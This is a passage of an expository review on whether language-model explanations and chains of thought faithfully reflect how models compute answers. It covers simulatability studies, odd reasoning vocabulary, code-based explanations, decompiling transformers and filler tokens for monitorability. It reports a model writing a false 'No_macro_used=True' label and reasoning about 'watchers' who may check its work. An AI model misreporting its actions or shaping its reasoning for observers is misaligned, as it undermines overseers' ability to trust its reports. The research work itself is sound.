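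The same distinction probably explains the mistake about 36 + 59. The model could report the result, 95, but had to reconstruct the method, because the estimate near 92 and the memorised rule about last digits may never have been in a form it could put into words. Nobody has tested this directly. The J-lens experiments used later models than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and swapping small numbers in those models often failed, either because they handle such numbers outside the J-space or because the lens represents the numbers poorly.

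Dehaene and colleagues write that human introspection is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and they cite the addition case as a sign that language models have the same limitation. A person who adds two numbers on paper, for example, can say that they carried the 1 because they noticed themselves doing it, but they usually can't say how they recognise a face.

A model's explanation can mix reports and reconstructions in one sentence. Suppose a model writes, "I worked out that the animal was a spider and then recalled that spiders have eight legs." The spider may come from its internal states. But "recalled" describes a process, and the model could have learned from its training text that people recall such facts. The spider could also be a reconstruction, because a model that reached "8" by another route could infer from the question that the explanation should mention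 a spider.

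## Can readers understand the text and predict the model from it?

A reader can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's other answers. If a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low, the reader should expect it to accept the same application with a much higher income. Researchers call the changed application a counterfactual. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation of one answer lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of the question.

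Some of these predictions would be right without any explanation. Suppose a reader knows only the model's original decisions and correctly predicts 60 of its 100 answers to changed applications. After reading the explanations, the reader gets 72 right. The gain is 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the explanations closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction:

share of gap closed = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.30

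### Pork belly in Casablanca

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to explanations that language models write in their own words. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to get there.

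For each explanation, language models wrote about ten related yes-or-no questions, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers left out questions for which it implied no answer. For example, an explanation that omnivores can eat meat implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks. GPT-3.5 gave the implied answer to about 77% of the remaining questions, and GPT-4 did so for 81% to 84%. Whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer made no consistent difference.

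People also rated how convincing each explanation was. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well the explanation predicted the model (about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between different people's ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more predictive.

The figure of about 80% has no baseline. Someone who knows the right answer and expects the model to know it too will often predict correctly without using the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this problem with simulatability tests in general.

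### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the baseline. They tested 18 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. Most of the datasets contained real records of patients, employees or bank customers, and one contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. A model might have to decide whether a patient has heart disease, then explain its decision. The counterfactual was a similar case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Five other language models predicted the model's answer to the counterfactual, first without the explanation and then with it.

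The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. On average, they closed 43% of it for diabetes and 6% for the driving dilemmas. No predictor could be perfect, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have closed only 78% of the gap. The explanations closed 36%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

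Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

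The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

| Family of models | Gap closed, own explanation | Gap closed, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation always improved predictions slightly more than one from another model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that others lack. But the other family's explanation gave about nine-tenths as much improvement, so most of the predictive value seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer, like the general theories Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers used to explain their choice of stockings.

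### A wrong account can predict well

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding 36 + 59. Tracing found a different method, but anyone who believed the model's explanation would still predict the right answer to 36 + 58. Two methods that give the same answers lead to the same predictions, so testing readers' predictions can't show which one the model used. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but nobody can read them and predict what it will do.

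Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness. But predictive value is better evidence of which features of a case push the model towards an answer than of how the model computes the answer from them.

Even when the test is used to find which features matter, its result depends on how the researchers change the questions. In the Titan example, readers who relied on the argument about methane lakes would predict the model's answers well if the new questions kept the professor's opinion, and badly if they removed it. Mayne and colleagues planted no such hints, so their results are compatible with the low disclosure rates in hint experiments.

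The benefit may also not extend to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a much larger one, with five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not help. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record lists a few features, and an explanation that picks out the important ones is immediately useful, whereas almost anything in a long transcript could matter.

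### People gain more confidence than accuracy

The predictors in these last two studies were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which closes about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

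The explanations made people much more confident without making them much better at the task, though some of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question a second time. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Participants' notes suggest why. They did well when the explanation gave a criterion that applied directly to the new question. When it didn't, a persuasive detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct guess. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

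In the same study, language models gained far more from the explanations, about 30 points on average for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. So we can't assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured apply to people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but both had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

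### Which sentence led to which

Readers of a chain of thought often want to know how the model got from one point to another, for example to find where an error began. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

The study used reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school maths problems. To find which earlier sentences a later one depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again with random sampling switched off. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the original depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which mattered, and showed, as a hint, how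 the later sentence would begin if that one were deleted.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A scientific background, familiarity with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

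In one problem, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model began the next one with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious choice, but deleting it made no difference.

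This example also shows a limit of the test. The 60 metres still appeared in the original problem, so deleting one restatement didn't remove the fact. Deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its calculation or answer. The experiment shows that people can't predict how the text would change after a deletion, though they may still understand the argument. They scored 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen, both below chance, possibly because they chose sentences that looked relevant but whose content the model could recover from elsewhere. Someone tracing an error through the text could likewise blame a sentence that the model didn't need.

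### When reasoning stops looking like English

All these experiments used text that people could read. Researchers call this property legibility, but some define it as whether a person can follow the reasoning, and others as whether a weaker model can check it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model can fill in.

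Training can make even single sentences hard to read. In 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, without first giving it examples of readable reasoning. The model often mixed languages within one chain of thought. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, so a chain with 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9 on an English question. The added reward slightly reduced the model's performance, according to a passage from DeepSeek's paper quoted in the comments on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, an essay by 1a3orn (2025).

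Some OpenAI models also mix languages, but they are better known for using English words oddly. Bronson Schoen described this vocabulary in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya also wrote about the vocabulary in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment blog.

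| Term | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|
| craft | Prepare the reply that the user will see |
| myself | The instance now reasoning, as distinct from "ChatGPT" |
| watchers | Someone or something that may check the work |
| Redwood | Almost anything to do with AI safety or testing (Redwood Research is a real organisation) |
| gloom | There is no solution |
| illusions | Sometimes a false appearance, often nothing clear |

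Readers can't always understand what a model writes in its reasoning. The essay by 1a3orn quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Schoen estimates that such terms make sense about a third of the time. Asking the model what the words mean doesn't help, because it doesn't recognise them outside its reasoning.

A dictionary wouldn't solve the problem either, because the terms change meaning during training. Early on, "watchers" and "scoreboard" might refer to something within the task, such as a part of the program that checks an answer. Later they more often refer to someone outside the task who might judge the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after extensive manual reading, because each word looks normal by itself. Schoen also told The Cognitive Revolution that the terms start out about as rare as in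 ordinary web pages, become much more common during training, and appear more often on science questions than in safety tests.

The strange wording continued in models after o3. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* notes that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions". Commenters on 1a3orn's essay report strange reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 4, but not from Anthropic's models. They could only guess whether Anthropic trains its models to write readable reasoning or shows an edited version of it.

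### Where the odd words come from

One explanation is that the words are shorthand. Reusing "watchers" for anyone who might check the work saves the model from spelling out the idea each time, as people do with private abbreviations in their notes. If the words help the model reach its answers, removing them should make it considerably less accurate.

They could also be leftovers of training. Reinforcement learning typically makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including parts that contributed nothing. If a model happens to write "marinade" after a good step and then solves the problem, training strengthens both. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then always wears them. If the words are leftovers, removing them should do little or no harm. Meta saw something similar when it trained a coding model. Gibberish first became rarer because it usually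 led to lower rewards, but it could later increase when some attempts that contained it succeeded.

Schoen emphasises that nothing in such training pushes the language back towards standard English. If the reward depends only on the result, training does not penalise a model for using a word strangely. This explains why odd usage persists, but not why a model starts using "marinade", so it is compatible with either of the other explanations. Schoen guesses that both play a part, and that the words become frequent by accident before the model sometimes starts to use them for a purpose.

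The available evidence is mostly against pure compression. The same chains of thought often copy out the entire question word for word, which doesn't save space, and neither does repeating nonsense dozens of times. 1a3orn also suggests that such passages might help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. Deleting the words is an imperfect test of all these ideas, since the model may do worse simply because the text has become unfamiliar.

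Plain wording makes an explanation more useful to a reader, but not more faithful. Schoen would be more worried by very polished reasoning than by strange wording, because the polish could mean that training had rewarded text for looking acceptable.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Many users never see the raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed it to both app users and developers, while Anthropic showed app users a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that for newer models, Anthropic and OpenAI gave developers summaries too, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model.

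The Claude summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning they replaced. Much of what they left out may have been repetition, so they probably lost less information than length. But some summaries also changed the content. One presented a value as definite when the model had only tentatively recalled it. Another covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and left out the mathematics. Schoen finds that summaries also soften the tone, for example by turning a complaint about an annoying problem into enthusiasm for a challenge.

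A summary can make the reasoning look more readable than it is. When the raw text contains "illusions" or "vantage", the summarising model has to leave the word out or choose a meaning for it. Schoen often couldn't find a meaning even after reading the full text. The summary also can't have helped to produce the answer, whereas a chain of thought may have. Someone who reads only the summary can't check it against the original text.

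## Is code a better explanation than prose?

Code is an attractive way to explain a model's behaviour because a program normally gives the same result on the same input whoever runs it, whereas two readers can disagree about what a paragraph of reasoning implies. But "explaining with code" can mean several things. A model can write a program that a computer runs to get the answer. People can study a model-written program for its own sake, regardless of what happened inside the model. Or researchers can try to recover a program from a network's weights, so that the code describes the network's own computation.

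### A word problem in two stages

Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left? A model that reasons in prose might write that the bagels cost $15 and that 23 − 15 = 8. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had models write a short program instead, along these lines:

```
spent = 5 * 3
left = 23 - spent
```

The model's work ends once it has translated the question into a program. A Python interpreter, the software that executes Python code, then runs the program and outputs 8. Nobody has to guess how the interpreter got that answer, because it only multiplied 5 by 3 and subtracted the result from 23.

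Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to improve accuracy, because models at the time often wrote the right steps but made arithmetic mistakes. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6% with prose reasoning and 72.0% by writing programs that an interpreter ran. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with prose reasoning and 61.2% with programs. They compared the prose reasoning for 25 of the new questions with the originals and found it nearly identical in 16, so the main problem was arithmetic. Most of the benefit of programs came from running the code, since Codex solved only 23.2% of the original questions when it wrote a program and worked out the result itself.

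Program of Thoughts, which another team published shortly afterwards, works in much the same way. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) instead wanted a chain of thought that was certain to be the real source of the answer. Their model wrote comments that split the question into smaller ones, with code under each comment, and a solver ran the code. They used Python for sums and dates, a logic language called Datalog for many factual questions, a planning language for a kitchen robot, and a small set of rules for family relationships.

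| Benchmark | Prose reasoning | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| SayCan (robot planning) | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Sports Understanding | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| StrategyQA (factual questions) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

These results are for Codex. The exception, StrategyQA, contains questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that prose reasoning got right and programs got wrong. In 29% of them, Codex wrote invalid Datalog, probably because its training data contained little of it. In another 24%, it kept generating smaller questions without stopping. For the question of whether potatoes are native to Europe, it generated at least 40, moving from the Andes to South America, the Earth, the universe and then invented kinds of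 "verse".

Codex is long obsolete, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in sums like these. Current assistants often run code as one step in a longer chain of thought. The interpreter then accounts for less of the answer, because the model decides in prose what to compute and what the result means.

### What the interpreter can't account for

A program can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question. One GSM8K problem concerns Martin, who will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. It asks how far apart his weight would be after five weeks on the two diets. Codex's program multiplied both rates by five and subtracted one from the other:

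8.75 − 6.25 = 2.5

But one number is a gain and the other is a loss, so the right answer is 8.75 + 6.25 = 15 pounds. The program faithfully shows where 2.5 came from, and a reader can find the wrong minus sign in it, but it gives no clue to why Codex treated a loss like a gain.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to program remains opaque. Of the 100 wrong answers they inspected on GSM8K, 95 went wrong at this step, and in the other 5 the benchmark's own answer was wrong. In 49 of the 95, Codex asked a wrong smaller question, and in 24 it asked a correct one but wrote code that didn't answer it. In 12 it misread the problem as it did with Martin, and in the remaining 10 it left out a necessary step or repeated itself until it ran out of space.

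*Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a solver, claims that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The formulation must be correct for the answer to be right, but not for the reasoning to be faithful as defined so far, since Martin's program really did produce 2.5.

How much a program explains also depends on how much of the reasoning it does. Lyu and colleagues' prompts include the question of whether "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is a plausible sentence. The program stores "football" as the player's sport and "hockey" as the sport that has pucks, then checks whether the two words are the same. The model supplied both words, which contain all the knowledge needed to answer. A model that had already reached the answer "implausible" could write the same program by picking two words that don't match.

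Deleting the program removes the answer, so code easily passes a test that prose reasoning often fails. But the worry about post-hoc reasoning still applies to how the model came to write the program, because a hint in the prompt could change which program it writes without leaving any trace in the code. To detect that influence, a researcher would have to remove the hint and compare the programs, just as with prose.

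A flawed program can reach the right answer. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to check programs whose answers were correct. The reviewers judged 92% of the programs for word problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, where the questions are yes-or-no and a wrong argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer. One StrategyQA program correctly linked Karachi with Alexander the Great's success, but relied on the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

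Sometimes a model also does part of the work after the code has run. On multiple-choice algebra questions, Lyu and colleagues' program calculates a number, and then the model picks the closest option. Chain of Code, a method described in the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses an interpreter where it can and has a language model imitate one where it can't, for instance when the code calls a function that is supposed to detect sarcasm. Those lines look like the rest of the program, but they give a reader no more assurance than prose would about how the model produced their results.

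### Labels that nothing enforces

Variable names make a large difference to a language model, although a Python interpreter treats a variable the same way whether it is called `money_left` or `e`. When Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful names with single letters in the examples they gave Codex, the share of GSM8K problems it solved fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% it solved with prose reasoning in the same comparison. Adding comments to explain the letters raised the share to 69.0%.

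Names and comments help the model write the program and help people read it, but the interpreter ignores what they mean, so a false comment doesn't cause an error. In Lyu and colleagues' programs, each comment contains a question and lists the earlier results that the question depends on. The code below the comment should use exactly those results. They estimate that between 1.0% and 8.9% of their programs, depending on the benchmark, broke this rule or a related one. When they rejected these programs, accuracy fell by up to 5.9 percentage points, so some of the rejected programs had given correct answers.

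A label in code can also be false. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, wrote a script that used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) but contained the line `No_macro_used=True`. Anyone who reads the commands can see that the label is wrong. This is an advantage over prose, because if the model had only written "I didn't use a macro" in a report, the reader would have had to find the script to check. But someone who only skims the variable names, or relies on a program that checks only the value of `No_macro_used`, would wrongly conclude that the script used no macro. The script also can't show why the model added the line, so researchers had to infer a motive from the model's activations.

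### When the program matters more than the model

Sometimes the program a model writes is interesting in itself, and nobody needs to know why the model wrote it. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model proposes short functions, a separate program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples for the next round. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a function that builds a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

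A mathematician would learn little from a bare list of 512 points, but could find a pattern in a function that generates them. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code and used it to guide a search for larger sets. The function explains why each point is in the set, and the scoring explains why that function was kept when others weren't. Neither explains why the language model proposed the function, but that doesn't matter for understanding the set.

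*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) used the same approach to find programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose between uncertain rewards. The programs predicted these choices better than the leading models scientists had written by hand. Because the code is meant to explain an animal, a faithful program would have to match what happens in the animal's brain. A program might predict a rat's choices without doing so, much as the school method of addition predicts Claude's sums without being the method Claude used.

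Code can also be easy to check and very hard to understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports successful computer checks of a later, 76,000-line version. The same reader could finish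 that one in 21 hours but probably wouldn't follow the argument.

With Lean, people don't have to trust the model or understand the proof. They still have to check that the theorem, as written in Lean, correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Martin's program went wrong at this kind of step, but a theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof, so people can examine it closely. They can then be sure that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Neither version of the proof records how Claude found it.

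### Writing a program into a transformer

None of this code describes the network that wrote it. A program that did would have to match what happens inside the network's layers. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, allows this comparison because its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects which positions to look at and another combines the values at those positions. Together they correspond to attention. Other operations work on one position at a time, as a feed-forward network does. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), every RASP program starts with only two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions.

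For example, a program in this style can find the most frequent letter in "abac". At the last position, it averages over all four letters with equal weight, which gives 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.25 for c. It then outputs the letter with the highest value. The program works for a text of any length, whereas a diagram of which positions influenced which would apply only to texts of one length.

Tracr, a 2023 tool, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. The resulting network contains only the components the program needs. Researchers can use such networks to test interpretability methods, because they know in advance what the right explanation is. But a compiled network hasn't learned anything from data, so it can't show whether trained networks contain similar programs.

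*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) moved closer to ordinary training. Its networks learn from data, but every variable and attention pattern must take one of a limited number of values. Each trained network converts directly into a program. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, point out that these programs can't easily represent continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

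### Recovering code from trained weights

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studies recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a single internal state forward. The paper's method, MIPS, converts this state into whole numbers, which reduces the network to a list of states and rules for moving between them. It then searches for formulas that reproduce the rules and writes them as Python. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote programs without a trained network to work from, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks, so looking inside the networks produced programs for 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not solve.

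Transformers are harder to convert into code, partly because they can store several pieces of information in overlapping directions of one vector. Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer to avoid this problem. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each layer adds new entries without changing the old ones. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small feed-forward unit usually combines just two numbers. Early in training, the network can blend several choices of what to copy or combine, and training gradually narrows these to one.

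The researchers then check whether each attention head follows a simple rule, such as always copying the previous value, and search for a formula that fits each feed-forward unit. One network had learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits was 1. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the code recovered from it was roughly:

v = 3.57 × (y − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

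output = −0.56 × v + 0.17 × x + 0.17 × y

This code is exact enough to run, but few readers could say what it does. Multiplying it out and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Even code taken straight from a network may need simplifying before it explains anything to a person.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate an entire ordinary transformer, built like a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, into a program in a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a step that rescales the vectors in each layer can be replaced by a simpler one, but the program is enormous because it needs separate variables for each path through the layers. They then remove every part that makes little difference to the network's predictions and replace what they can of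 the rest with standard operations. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to three, which do what the "abac" example does.

| Method | Networks | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent networks | 62 algorithmic tasks | Code solves 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small transformers of a special design | 24 tasks with whole numbers, 5 with continuous quantities | Code is fully accurate on 20 of the 24 and has small errors on the 5 |
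| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers, typically with 1 to 4 layers | 11 algorithmic tasks, 17 artificial languages | Code matches the network on at least 90% of inputs for 8 tasks and 9 languages |

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark left out tasks whose rule their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. Accuracy on the four tasks that fell short ranged from 99% for adding binary numbers to 2% for simulating motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues' design also limits what a network can do, because a task that needs information from many positions at once may need more layers as the input gets longer.

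Under Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold, a program can count as a success and still disagree with the network on one input in ten. Their results also depended on how well the network had learned its task. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The method succeeded on 8 tasks and 9 languages, but only with networks that still worked on the longer inputs. The researchers think the networks that failed on longer inputs probably rely on a patchwork of heuristics for which no short program exists. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five languages where the network did work on longer inputs, so a failure doesn't prove that no simple program exists.

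When recovery works, the code can show which of several possible methods a network uses, even if all of them give the same answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the larger of the last two numbers. The recovered code took the previous number and added the difference whenever the current number was larger. They then trained another network without the feed-forward units that do arithmetic. It learned to compare the two numbers through attention and copy the larger one. The recovered programs differ because the two networks compute their answers differently, even though those answers are essentially the same.

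Nobody has recovered a program from a whole language model. Huang and colleagues doubt that one would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it might contain small programs for particular tasks. One of the programs they recovered copies a string by finding where the current token appeared before and outputting the token that came next. Researchers had already found attention heads that do the same thing in real language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding is a less promising candidate for turning into code. It combines a memorised table of last digits with a rough estimate, which could be written as code, but the code might not be much shorter than the table.

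### Discrete codes in larger models

Another approach makes a larger model's internal states more like those of ordinary software, which are usually discrete, instead of producing a complete program. A Stanford AI Lab article on *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes how to restrict a transformer's activations to a limited set of values. After each attention head and each feed-forward network, the researchers insert a codebook, a list of vectors learned during training. The model compares its activation with every vector in the codebook, picks the few most similar, and passes on only their sum.

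The first test used artificial sequences with a known structure, generated by a simple machine with 100 states that moved at random from each state to one of ten others. Each state appeared as two digits, so the path from 42 to 95 to 12 became 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. The transformer had to work out which state the machine was in and predict the next digit. It learned to give almost every state its own code. When a code was active, the machine was in the matching state more than 97% of the time. Replacing one code with another shifted the model's predictions towards those for the other state, so the model was using the codes.

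The method also worked in language models with over 400 million parameters, with little loss of accuracy in predicting text. Some codes became active for months, for names beginning with B, or near words about flowers. Activating a code for football or dragons made the model bring that subject into its text. But many codes in the larger model had no obvious meaning, and even those that did resemble a list of a program's variables without the lines that compute one from another. The article leaves open whether anyone can find those connections automatically.

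Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, applied codebooks to existing models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They trained a separate network that takes an activation from a lower layer, usually layer 8, matches it with a code, and tries to reconstruct the activation at layer 12. The original model is unchanged, so it loses no accuracy. But the part of the network that does the reconstruction also receives the activation from before the matching, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the codes captured everything that mattered.

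To test whether a code was important, the researchers removed its direction from the activations and checked whether a small classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8%. That is far worse than guessing, so removing the code seems to have reversed most of the classifier's answers. For LLaMA-2-7b, accuracy was still 81%. The researchers trained the classifier themselves, so these figures show what information the codes carry, but not whether either model would have behaved differently without them.

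## How much can a model work out without writing anything readable?

Written reasoning can explain only the steps that a model uses the text to work out. If the model could have solved a problem without writing, it didn't have to write down how it solved it. How much a reader can rely on the text therefore depends partly on how much the model can work out without it.

### Needing to write and tending to write

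*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose many signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the best-known argument that models must reason in text to solve hard problems. Hard tasks need working memory to store intermediate results for later use. In a transformer, only a written token can carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom, so a long enough chain of steps that depend on each other must pass through the text.

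This shows that the model uses something in the text, but not that a person can understand it. To argue that a person can, Korbak and colleagues point to pretraining, which teaches models to use words much as people do. They also accept that a chain of thought may contain only part of the relevant reasoning, even on a hard task.

They distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. The first is necessity, when the model can't do the task without writing, such as tracking five cups through a long list of swaps. The second is propensity, when the model could answer at once but tends to write out its thinking anyway. For example, a model that writes three paragraphs about Titan's atmosphere before naming nitrogen as the main gas could probably have answered without them.

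According to Korbak and colleagues, the usual tests of faithfulness don't separate a model's need to write out its reasoning from its propensity to do so. The hint experiments mostly test propensity. A model doesn't need a long chain of steps to follow a professor's suggestion, so it can do so without mentioning the professor in its reasoning. Even if models rarely disclose such hints, they may still need to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

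### Dots in place of reasoning

The simplest way to measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning is to make it answer immediately. But this may underestimate the model, because a chain of thought both records intermediate results in words and gives the model more positions at which to compute before it answers.

Filler tokens give a model only extra positions at which to compute. For example, a researcher might put the numbers from 1 to 100 between every question and its answer. The sequence is always the same, so it carries no information about the problem. But the model still computes activations at each position, and it can use them through attention when it produces the answer.

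Filler doesn't make the computation deeper, because results still can't return to lower layers. We should therefore expect filler to help with work a model can do in parallel, such as looking up two separate facts, but not with following a very long list of cup swaps.

When Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots in 2023, accuracy didn't improve. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only on parallel tasks and after training designed for the purpose. Ryan Greenblatt found in 2025 that recent frontier models benefited from filler without that training, and that repeating the question could also help. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that with 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that link three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

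### Thirteen models, seventeen fillers

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested filler on 13 models with three artificial tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested expressions such as ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The prompt told the model to answer immediately and usually included ten worked examples. Where they could, the researchers wrote the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's reply themselves, so that it could not reason in words before answering.

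The largest gains were about 13 percentage points. These are some of the results when the filler was counting from 1 to 100:

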